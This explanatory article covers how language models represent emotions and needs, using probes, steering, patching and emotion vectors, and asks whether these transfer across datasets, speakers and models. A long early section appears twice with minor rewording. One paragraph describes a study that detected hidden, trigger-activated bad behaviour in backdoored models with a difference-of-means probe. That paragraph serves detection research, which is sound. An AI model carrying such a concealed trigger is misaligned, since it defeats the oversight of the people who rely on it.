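# How learned models represent human needs and states, and whether those representations generalise across contexts

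## What is a representation of a human need or state, and what would it mean for it to generalise?

In machine learning, a representation is a pattern in a model's internal numbers that varies with some property of the input and that later steps of the computation can use. Language models form such patterns for grammar, topic and many other properties of text, and systems that work on voices, faces or heart rate form them too. Some of these patterns vary with a person's condition, such as whether the writer of a message is frightened or short of food. Researchers usually find such a pattern in one dataset, with one set of labels. Whether it generalises to another context, such as a different language or speaker, depends on whether we mean that an observer can read the state from the model there, that the pattern is still the same, or that the model uses it.

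### Need, emotion, mood, belief and social state

A need is something a person requires for survival or well-being, whether or not they feel or mention it. A woman who lost her job this morning needs money for food and rent, and perhaps the companionship she had at work. If she has forgotten that her health insurance came through her employer, she still needs cover.

Her emotions are short reactions to something in particular, such as fear about the next rent payment or anger at the manager. A mood lasts longer and has no definite object. Three weeks on, she may feel low all day without being able to say what about. A belief is something she takes to be true, and it can be false. She may think her colleagues wanted her gone when they had heard nothing about it. Her social state is her standing in relation to other people. She is unemployed, depends on her partner's salary, and is no longer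 a colleague of the people she used to have lunch with.

Representing a belief requires separating how things are from how someone thinks they are. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the false-belief task, which psychologists use to test whether children can do this. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave, then sees the object move to another place. A child who understands that other people have their own beliefs expects the character to look in the first place.

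Emotions also depend on how a person interprets events. Appraisal theories in psychology trace an emotion to the person's evaluation of an event, for instance as unfair, threatening or under her control. A colleague who lost his job the same morning may be delighted if he had meant to leave anyway and now gets severance pay.

These conditions show up in text in different ways. Someone who writes "They've let me go. Can I still get my prescription on the old insurance?" states an event and implies a need. The message contains no emotion words, but most readers would still guess that the writer is worried.

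### From words to activations

Today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a component called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. For example, the vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the traces of the animal once attention brings in "baseball" from earlier in the sentence.

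The list of numbers at a given layer and position is an activation, written *h* below. In language models it typically has several thousand entries. The layers do not replace it wholesale. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream:

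new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The stream at layer 20 is therefore the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP components of the first 20 layers have added. Something layer 5 added can remain in the sum long after the last component that uses it.

### Reading a state: probes and differences of means

To find out whether activations carry information about distress, a researcher collects messages with the labels "distressed" and "neutral", runs each through the model, and saves *h* at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to these saved activations. It has one weight for each entry of *h* and one constant, and it computes

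score = w·h + b

where w·h means: multiply each entry of *h* by its weight and add up the results. With three entries instead of thousands, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.2 give 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.3. The score is above zero, so the probe classifies the message as distressed. Researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a random distressed message gets a higher score than a random neutral one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

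A difference of means is even simpler. The researcher averages *h* over the distressed messages and subtracts its average over the neutral ones. The result is a direction in activation space, which can be used as w. Emotion vectors are a variant that subtracts the average over other emotions instead of the neutral average.

The difference of means and the best probe generally point in different directions. Suppose *h* has two entries, and distressed messages average one unit higher than other messages on entry one but no higher on entry two. Within each group, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0), but the best linear classifier points along (1, −0.8). It subtracts entry two, which carries no information about distress on its own, because this cancels much of the noise in entry one. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the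 AUROC is about 0.76 for the difference of means and about 0.88 for the classifier. A good detector can therefore use parts of the activation that are not themselves related to distress.

A high probe score shows that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But the probe may be detecting something that correlates with distress in the data rather than distress itself. A low score is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

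### Changing a state: steering and patching

Probes only read. To learn what an activation does, researchers change it while the model runs.

Steering adds a direction v to the activation h, so that the model continues from h + αv, where α sets the strength. If adding a distress direction turns a chatbot's replies from brisk to consoling, that is evidence that the direction influences the replies, but it does not explain how. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector may change several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use, and that a direction found on one set of texts may fail on another. Adding almost any direction will also change the output somehow if α is large enough. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) handles this by comparing directions at an equal side effect, measured as the change in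 the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences.

With that control, they tested directions ranging from the probe kind to the difference of means, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. The best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best direction for steering it. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept that they tried, directions nearer the difference of means steered better. This is one preprint, and neither concept is an emotion, though sentiment is close to valence (how pleasant a state is). Still, the constructed case above gives a reason to expect the result, because part of any push along (1, −0.8) changes an entry that has no connection with distress.

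Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. A researcher might run a model on "They let me go this morning" and save the activation at the last word, then run it on "They promoted me this morning" and insert the saved activation at the same place. The effect of the patch is the change it causes in a measure chosen beforehand, such as how much likelier the model is to open with condolences than with congratulations. A large effect shows that something in the copied activation influences that output. It may not be distress, because the copied activation also includes everything else that differs between the two sentences. A narrower version copies only the component of the activation along a probe's direction, which tests the probe's finding more directly. In both versions, the result may depend on which layer and position the researcher picks.

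Researchers can also remove a direction by subtracting from *h* its component along w. If the model then stops consoling people, the component mattered. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

### Why a readable property need not be a used one

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which a model's scores reveal a writer's state but its choice of reply doesn't depend on that state. The paper uses an abstract label, replaced here with "distress". The model scores two replies and picks the one with the higher score. "Carry on as normal" always scores 0, while "Offer help" scores −1 if the writer is in distress and −2 if not. Anyone who can see the scores can tell without error which writers are in distress, but the model never offers help.

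Trained models show the same gap, though less cleanly. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that researchers have used probes to recover the correct answers to questions that the model went on to answer wrongly. Sometimes the information is left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have found a property related to the one it was built to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category (noun, verb and so on) that does well only because the activations encode which word it is, and most words belong to one category.

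Fields differ on whether information that a model never uses counts as a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of the term by four aspects: whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system in fact uses it. On the loosest definition, a person's heart rate represents her excitement because the two are correlated. Format matters because information can be present but hard to extract. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify the object in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple readout could identify it. Linear probing tests whether information is in a usable format, but not whether the model uses it.

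## What is a representation of a human need or state, and what would it mean for it to generalise?

In machine learning, a representation is a pattern in a model's internal numbers that varies with some property of the input and that later steps of the computation can use. Language models form such patterns for grammar, topic and other properties of text, and systems that work on voices, faces or heart rate form them too. Some of these patterns vary with a person's need or state, such as whether the writer of a message is short of food or frightened. Researchers usually find such a pattern in one dataset, with one set of labels. Whether it generalises to other settings, such as another language or speaker, depends on whether we mean that an observer can still read the state from the model, that the pattern is still the same, or that the model uses it.

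### Need, emotion, mood, belief and social state

A need is something a person requires for survival or well-being, whether or not they feel it or mention it. A woman who lost her job this morning needs money for food and rent, and perhaps the companionship she had at work. If her health insurance came through her employer, she also needs new cover, even if she has forgotten that the old policy was tied to her job.

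Her emotions are short reactions to something in particular, such as fear at the thought of the next rent payment or anger at the manager. A mood lasts longer and has no definite object. Three weeks later she may feel low all day and be unable to say what she feels low about. A belief is something she takes to be true, and it can be false. She may think her colleagues wanted her gone when they had heard nothing about her losing the job. Her social state is her standing in relation to other people. She is unemployed, depends on her partner's salary, and is no longer a colleague of the people she used to have lunch with.

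Representing a belief requires separating how things are from how someone thinks they are. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the false-belief task, which psychologists use to test whether children can do this. A child sees a character put an object in one place and leave, then sees someone move the object. A child who understands that other people have their own beliefs expects the character to look in the original place.

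Emotions also depend on how a person interprets events. Appraisal theories in psychology trace an emotion to the person's judgments about an event, such as whether it is unfair, threatening or under her control. A colleague who lost his job the same morning may be delighted if he had meant to leave anyway and now gets severance pay.

These conditions appear in text in different ways. Someone who writes "They've let me go. Can I still get my prescription on the old insurance?" states an event and implies a need. The message contains no emotion words, but most readers would guess that the writer is worried.

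### From words to activations

Most of today's language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and another called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the traces of the animal after attention brings in "baseball" from earlier in the sentence.

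The list of numbers at a given layer and position is an activation, written *h* below. In current language models it typically has several thousand entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe how each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

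The stream at layer 20 is therefore the original token vector plus everything the first 20 layers have added. What layer 5 added can remain in the sum many layers after the last component that uses it.

### Reading a state: probes and differences of means

To find out whether activations carry information about distress, a researcher collects messages with the labels "distressed" and "neutral", runs each through the model, and saves *h* at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to these saved activations. It has one weight for each entry of *h* and one constant, and it computes

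score = w·h + b

where w·h means: multiply each entry of *h* by its weight and add up the results. With three entries instead of thousands, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.2 give 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.3. The score is above zero, so the probe classifies the message as distressed. Researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a random distressed message gets a higher score than a random neutral one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

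A difference of means is simpler still. The researcher averages *h* over the distressed messages and subtracts its average over the neutral ones. The result is a direction in activation space that w can point along. Emotion vectors are a variant that uses the average over other emotions instead of the neutral average.

The difference of means and the best probe usually point in different directions. Suppose *h* has two entries, and distressed messages average one unit higher on the first and the same on the second. Within each group, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0), but the best linear classifier points along (1, −0.8). It subtracts the second entry because doing so cancels much of the noise in the first. If the activations in each group are normally distributed, this raises the AUROC from about 0.76 to about 0.88. A good detector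 can therefore use parts of the activation that carry no information about distress on their own.

A high probe score shows that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show whether the probe has found distress or something else that correlates with distress in the data. A low score is weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

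### Changing a state: steering and patching

Probes only read. To learn what an activation does, researchers change it while the model runs.

Steering adds a direction v to the activation h, so that the model continues from h + αv, where α sets the strength. If adding a distress direction makes a chatbot's replies turn from brisk to consoling, that is evidence that the direction influences the replies, but it does not explain how. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector may change several features at once or work through an unintended pathway, and that a direction found on one set of texts may fail on another. Almost any direction will also change the output somehow if α is large enough. To account for this, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare directions at an equal side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token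 predictions on neutral sentences.

With that control, they tested directions ranging from the probe kind to the difference of means, for truthfulness and sentiment, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that detected the concept best was different from the one that steered it best, and steering worked better with directions nearer the difference of means. This is one preprint, and neither concept is an emotion, though positive against negative sentiment is close to valence (how pleasant a state is). Still, the constructed case above would lead us to expect this result, because steering along (1, −0.8) puts part of the push into an entry that has no connection with distress.

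Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. A researcher might run a model on "This morning they fired me" and save the activation at the last word, then run it on "This morning they promoted me" and insert the saved activation at the same place. The effect of the patch is how much it changes a measure chosen beforehand, such as how much more likely the model is to open with condolences than with congratulations. A large effect shows that something in the copied activation influences that output, but it may not be distress, because the copy also carries over everything else that differs between the two sentences. Copying only the component of the activation that lies along a probe's direction tests the probe's finding more directly. With either method, the result may depend on which layer and position the researcher picks.

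We can also remove a direction by subtracting from *h* its component along *w*. If the model then stops consoling people, the component contributed to that behaviour. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

### Why a readable property need not be a used one

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of the gap using an abstract label, which we can replace with "distress". A model scores two replies and picks the one with the higher score. "Carry on as normal" always scores 0, while "Offer help" scores −1 if the writer is in distress and −2 if not. Anyone who can see the scores can tell without error which writers are in distress, but the model never offers help because that reply always scores below 0.

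Trained models show the same gap, though less clearly. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that researchers have used probes to recover the correct answer in cases where the model's output was a hallucination. Sometimes the information a probe finds is left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have found a related property instead of the one researchers were looking for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category (noun, verb and so on) that may succeed because the activations encode which word it is.

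Fields differ on what counts as a representation, including whether information that a model never uses qualifies. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four aspects: whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. On the loosest view, a person's heart rate represents her excitement because the two are correlated. Format matters because information can be present but not readily usable. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify the object in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple readout could name it.

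*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a pattern represents a property only if the model uses the information for its task and the pattern could misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the need for the second condition. A more lenient definition requires only that later computation *can* use the pattern. Patterns found by a linear probe can then count as representations, and whether the model actually uses them is a separate question to test with steering and patching.

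For some purposes, a representation only needs to be readable. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied language models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. They took a difference of means between pairs of prompts in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The resulting direction picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although the prompts contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. A distress alarm could work the same way, even in a model whose replies took no account of distress, provided it went off for the right messages.

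### Where the labels come from

The right messages depend on who supplied the labels. A label can record what the writer or speaker meant to express, what an outside annotator understood, or what the person reports having felt. Suppose the woman who lost her job posts "Plot twist! On to new adventures." She wants the post to look cheerful, and a stranger labels it as optimism. That evening she tells a friend that she was terrified when she wrote it. The post is a positive example of fear if the label records what she reported feeling, but a negative example if it records what she meant to express or what the stranger understood.

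Labels for acted speech record the emotion the actor intended to convey. The CREMA-D dataset consists of 7,442 clips in which 91 actors speak set sentences, each with one of six intended emotions. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* reports that listeners who heard only the audio recognised the intended emotion 40.9% of the time. Random guessing would give about 17%, so the voices did convey some information about the intended emotion, but a model that reproduced the listeners' answers perfectly would still give the wrong label for most clips.

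Large datasets mostly rely on outside annotators. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well such annotators do, using 729 social media posts from 123 people. The writers labelled their own posts with 27 emotions or "neutral", and then other people and five language models labelled the same posts. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Language models matched the writers' labels better than human annotators did, with an average F1 score (which accounts for both missed and false labels, with 1 as the best value) of 0.40. Annotators of the writer's own age group, gender and race reached 0.32, and others 0.28. These figures are harder to interpret because the writers marked the emotions they believed the post *expressed*, which is closer to intention than to a report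 of what they felt.

Agreement was also low in customer-service chats. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found that self-reports and outside labels agreed at only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure with the same end points as kappa. Part of the reason is that readers reconstruct the writer's appraisal of the event and get it wrong. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) describes crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,600 descriptions of events that had caused the writers a particular emotion. For 1,200 of them, five readers each tried to guess the emotion. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) gives the example of a writer who had organised an aunt's funeral service. Most readers thought the event was sad, but the writer was proud of it. Interpreting the event as sad went with low ratings of control over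 the situation, and pride went with high ones.

It can also be unclear whose emotion a label describes. Many datasets assign one emotion to a whole text, and *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) argues that this oversimplifies texts about several people. In a text about a firing, for example, the manager may feel relief even if the person fired does not.

### What changes when the context changes

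Five changes of context matter most for human states. A change of dataset, say from forum posts to helpline chats, can also change the topics, the length of the texts and the annotators. The language can change. The medium can change, as when the woman phones her sister and her voice shakes. The speaker can change, and some people write "devastated" about something as minor as a late train. The relationship between the people involved can also change, and "I'm fine, don't worry" may be true when she writes it to a former client but false when she writes it to her mother.

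Any of these can change the inputs, x, or the meaning of the label, y. When only the inputs change, the new texts or recordings look different, but an input of a given kind still deserves the same label, so p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. When the meaning of the label changes, p(y | x) changes, and a recording that used to be labelled "excited" may now be labelled "calm". More varied training inputs may help with new inputs, but they cannot help when the label's meaning has changed, because the training labels still have the old meaning.

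El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, report figures that separate the two fairly well. They trained a speech model, WavLM, on podcast clips to predict observers' ratings of arousal, or how intense a state is. Speech researchers call this "activation", which is unrelated to a network's activations. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

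| Test recordings | Whose ratings | Agreement on arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Other clips from the podcast dataset | Observers | 0.65 |
| Monologues from another dataset, MuSE | Observers | 0.48 |
| The same MuSE monologues | The speakers themselves | 0.03 |

The model lost about a quarter of its score on new recordings. It lost nearly all of its score for arousal when speakers' own ratings replaced observers' ratings of the same monologues. The comparison is imperfect because observers rated short segments and speakers rated whole monologues, but averaging the model's predictions over the segments did not help. In MuSE, observers' and speakers' ratings of arousal do not agree (−0.04), so a model that accurately predicted observers' ratings could not also predict speakers' ratings. For valence the loss was smaller, from 0.42 to 0.26.

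The relationship case is hard to classify because the classification depends on what the input x includes. If x is only the text "I'm fine, don't worry", the link between text and state differs between a message to a client and one to a mother, so this looks like a change in p(y | x). If x also includes the recipient, then x itself differs between the two messages, and a model that uses the recipient could get both right.

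### A probe that reads only emotion words

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. For distress in text, emotion words are the obvious candidate. *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020) suggested that nearly all text-emotion systems of the time learned word associations rather than interpreting events.

Suppose a probe only detects emotion words. In the training data, 95 of 100 distressed messages contain one, and so do 5 of 100 neutral messages. The probe classifies 95 of each correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. It would score about the same on new messages from the same source, so the usual held-out test would not show that it detects emotion words rather than distress.

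The probe does worse in a setting where people say what happened but not how they feel, such as letters to a landlord. If 30 of 100 distressed messages and 5 of 100 neutral ones contain an emotion word, the probe classifies 30 distressed and 95 neutral messages correctly, which is 125 of 200, or 62.5%. It now misses 70 of the 100 distressed people instead of 5, while its errors on neutral messages do not change. Its AUROC, with ties counting half, falls from 0.95 to 0.625.

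Testing on equal numbers of distressed and neutral messages also makes the probe look better than it is. If only 1 message in 100 came from someone in distress, the probe would raise 30 correct alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 messages.

Despite the probe's low score, the model may have a good representation of distress that does not depend on emotion words, in a direction that the fitting procedure had no reason to prefer. Fitting a second probe on labelled messages from the new setting would help to test this. If the second probe does well, the information is present in the model's activations, and the remaining question is whether any single direction works in both settings.

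### Three tests of transfer

The most common test is whether the probe still classifies correctly when the researcher applies it to new data without changing w or b. Between datasets, this is called a cross-corpus test. Accuracy and AUROC are more informative together than alone. If every score drops by the same amount in the new setting, the ranking of messages and the AUROC don't change, but accuracy may fall sharply because the cut-off is in the wrong place. Adjusting b corrects the cut-off, but it doesn't fix a probe that has learned emotion words.

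Another test is whether the geometry is preserved. The researcher computes directions separately in each setting and measures the angle between them, or compares the whole arrangement, checking, for example, whether fear lies near anger and far from joy in both. Baker and colleagues describe a standard method for comparing arrangements, representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between all pairs of items in one system with the distances between the same pairs in another. Matching distances do not guarantee that a probe will transfer. If the new setting rotated every activation by the same amount, the distances would stay the same, but the old probe could fail because w would now point the wrong way. Conversely, a probe for distress against neutral may keep working even if fear and anger trade places. Baker and colleagues stress that linear decoding and similarity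 analysis both show only what a system could use.

The most demanding test is whether an intervention still has its effect in a new context. For example, a researcher can build a steering vector from forum posts, add it to a model that is handling helpline chats, and check whether the replies change as they did before. A fair comparison also requires measuring the effects of a vector built from the helpline chats and of a random vector with the same side effect.

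Sadeghi and Becker made this kind of comparison between models instead of between settings. They fitted a map on neutral text and used it to transfer directions from one model to another. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A transferred difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, but nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance.

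## How do language models represent emotions?

A language model learns by predicting the next token in text written mostly by people, and what people write depends partly on how they feel. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) give the example that a frustrated customer words a reply differently from a satisfied one. A model that has encoded the frustration from earlier messages can predict the reply better, so training should favour internal patterns that track it. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary by Anthropic, which ran the study and makes the model, extends the argument to other psychological and physiological states. If the argument is right, models should also encode states such as hunger and tiredness.

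Training rewards tracking a feeling only where the feeling affects the text, though. The woman who posted "Plot twist! On to new adventures" was terrified, but if nothing she writes afterwards shows it, encoding her terror would not improve the model's predictions. Encoding hidden feelings is more useful in fiction, because a narrator often reveals what a character is hiding and the plot may depend on it. So we should expect models to encode expressed emotions fairly well, and hidden ones mainly where text tends to reveal them. The argument also doesn't establish what form the encoding takes, since loose associations between words would improve predictions too.

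### The sentiment neuron and the sentiment direction

Early evidence came from a recurrent network rather than a transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the network, which processes text in order and carries forward a running summary, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character), without sentiment labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's 4,096 internal units to separate positive from negative reviews, and found that one unit accounted for nearly all of its accuracy. A cut-off on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

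The unit also affected the network's output. The network generated positive reviews when the researchers held the unit at 1 and negative ones when they held it at −1, though some of the negative reviews still contained a positive sentence.

The network did less well on other kinds of review. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy barely improved after about ten labelled examples. With the full training set it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier that used only common words and phrases. Radford and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews depend on things like hospitality and atmosphere, which don't come up in product reviews. Sentiment in a review is also a judgement of a product, which is not the same as the reviewer's emotional state, since an unhappy person can still rate a product highly.

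A single neuron is a special case of a direction, with every weight but one equal to zero. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction in transformers that separates positive from negative text across a range of models and tasks. When they removed it while a model classified sentences from film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy on an evenly balanced test would fall to about 60%.

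Removing the sentiment direction only at commas reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must be storing the sentiment of the preceding words there, where later tokens can access it through attention. Tigges and colleagues found the same effect at names. A researcher who saves activations only at emotional words could therefore miss a good part of what the model encodes.

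A single direction may be too simple a description of how language models represent sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether the representation also depends on how a text uses sentiment. It studies pairs of texts that describe the same event, one positively and one negatively.

### How to extract an emotion vector

Fear and anger are both negative, so a sentiment direction barely distinguishes them. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a separate direction for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

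To create their data, the researchers first had the model write 12 one-paragraph stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a student learning that a scholarship application was rejected. By the numbers in their description, that makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, body language, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. In one story for "nervous", a player paces outside the coach's office with sweaty palms.

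The researchers then ran the stories through the same model and saved the residual stream at each layer. They averaged it over the tokens of each story from the 50th onward, since the emotion may not be apparent before that, and then over all the stories for one emotion. Call the result m_e for emotion e. Subtracting the average over all the emotions gives a raw vector:

u_e = m_e − (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_171) / 171

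The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction by Claude. It also largely cancels out the topics, because the stories for every emotion cover the same 100.

The raw vectors still responded to some things that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers had a model write emotionally neutral dialogues in which a person asks for help and an AI provides it, with no pleasantries. They ran a principal component analysis on the activations for these dialogues. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They kept the first K directions, p_1 to p_K, which together explained 50% of the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector:

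v_e = u_e − [(u_e·p_1) p_1 + … + (u_e·p_K) p_K]

A toy example with three emotions and three-entry vectors shows both steps. Suppose the story averages are (5, 3, 2) for "afraid", (5, −1, 0) for "calm" and (5, 1, 1) for "joyful". Their mean is (5, 1, 1), and subtracting it from the "afraid" average gives the raw vector (0, 2, 1). The first entry is now zero because it was the same in all the stories. If neutral dialogues vary mainly in the third entry, perhaps because it follows sentence length, then p_1 = (0, 0, 1), and removing the component along p_1 gives the final vector (0, 2, 0).

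The 50% threshold is a judgement call, since a direction that varies in neutral text could also carry some emotional information. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings held without this step. Each vector also describes an emotion relative to the other 170, so adding twenty more words for fear to the list would have moved the average towards fear and changed every vector.

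Each label records the emotion Claude was instructed to depict, as with acted speech. The researchers checked ten stories for each of thirty emotions by hand. This shows that the stories convey the intended emotion to a reader, but not how well the vectors match what real people feel, because the characters are fictional.

The researchers first checked the vectors by looking at which tokens each one makes more likely. The "desperate" vector raised the probability of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised that of "grief" and "lonely". The vectors also activated strongly on passages that fit their emotions in documents unrelated to the stories, and activated on some descriptions of situations that never name an emotion.

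### Valence and arousal

Among the 171 emotion vectors from Claude, those for similar emotions point in similar directions. The vector for fear is close to the one for anxiety, for example, while those for joy and sadness point in partly opposite directions.

Sofroniew and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the emotion vectors. The first component explains 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. These components look like valence and arousal, the two dimensions psychologists often use to arrange human emotions on a roughly circular map called the affective circumplex.

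To check this, the researchers compared the components with human ratings from an earlier psychological study, which covered 45 of the 171 words. The first component correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66. This means the components and ratings share about two thirds of their variation for pleasantness and a little under half for arousal. Arousal was also harder to locate because in some layers it was spread across the second and third components.

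The two components leave 59% of the variance unexplained. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, so they would sit close together on a map with only these two axes, but their full vectors can differ in the remaining directions.

The researchers treated this geometry as a sanity check and did not find it particularly surprising. They expected that a simple embedding model, which turns text into vectors, might show similar structure on the same stories, or even on the emotion words alone. The geometry therefore does not necessarily show that the model has a sophisticated grasp of emotion.

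Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested something close to this in Google's Gemma 2 27B. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories using the original study's instructions, then built two sets of emotion vectors. The first came from layer 31 of 46, about two thirds of the way through the model, as in the original study. The second came from averaging the fixed vectors that Gemma assigns to tokens before any layer has run, which ignores word order and context.

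| Vectors from | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors alone | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Layer 31 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Much of the structure was present before the network had computed anything. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.99 at layer 31. The stories never name their emotion, but words for trembling hands or wide grins are enough to roughly identify it. Finding valence in a model's emotion vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model interprets situations.

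Arousal is the exception, since very little of it showed up in the token vectors. The gap is smaller but still large (0.28 against 0.62) without the step that removes neutral components. A racing heart can accompany terror or delight, so intensity may depend more on how the words combine.

### Other models and other stories

The layer-31 results also replicate the Claude findings. Gemma's first component explained 26.7% of the variance and its second 13.4%, close to the 26% and 15% reported for Claude. (Hollowell points out that some of the original paper's charts give 27% and 14% instead.) Because he compared only 45 words, his 95% interval for Gemma's valence correlation is wide, from 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference between Gemma's 0.72 and Claude's 0.81 could be chance.

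The model he used had been pretrained but not trained to act as an assistant. That supports the prediction argument, because the geometry evidently forms without anyone training the model to sound caring. In related work on Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors before and after assistant training and found similar patterns of activation, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. However, they assumed that each vector kept its meaning through the training and did not test whether the directions had moved.

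Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated, even though his correlation of 0.67 matches the original. Arousal appeared only in later layers, and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions. When he reran the analysis on the 45 words with human ratings, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. He also sorted the vectors into ten clusters to group the emotions into families. The boundaries between these families changed noticeably with the random starting point, although joy, anger and fear kept recognisable cores.

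Both of these studies used stories written by Claude, so neither could show how much the results depend on which model writes the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions and was then run on both sets. The table shows the best correlations from this study beside the earlier ones.

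| Model | Who wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The valence result holds regardless of the stories' source. The arousal result more than doubles in both models when the stories come from Gemma-4, so the increase can't be explained by each model handling its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma-4's stories vary more in intensity and contain more bodily cues, but they did not analyse the texts. If they are right, a weak arousal axis may be due more to the stories than to the model.

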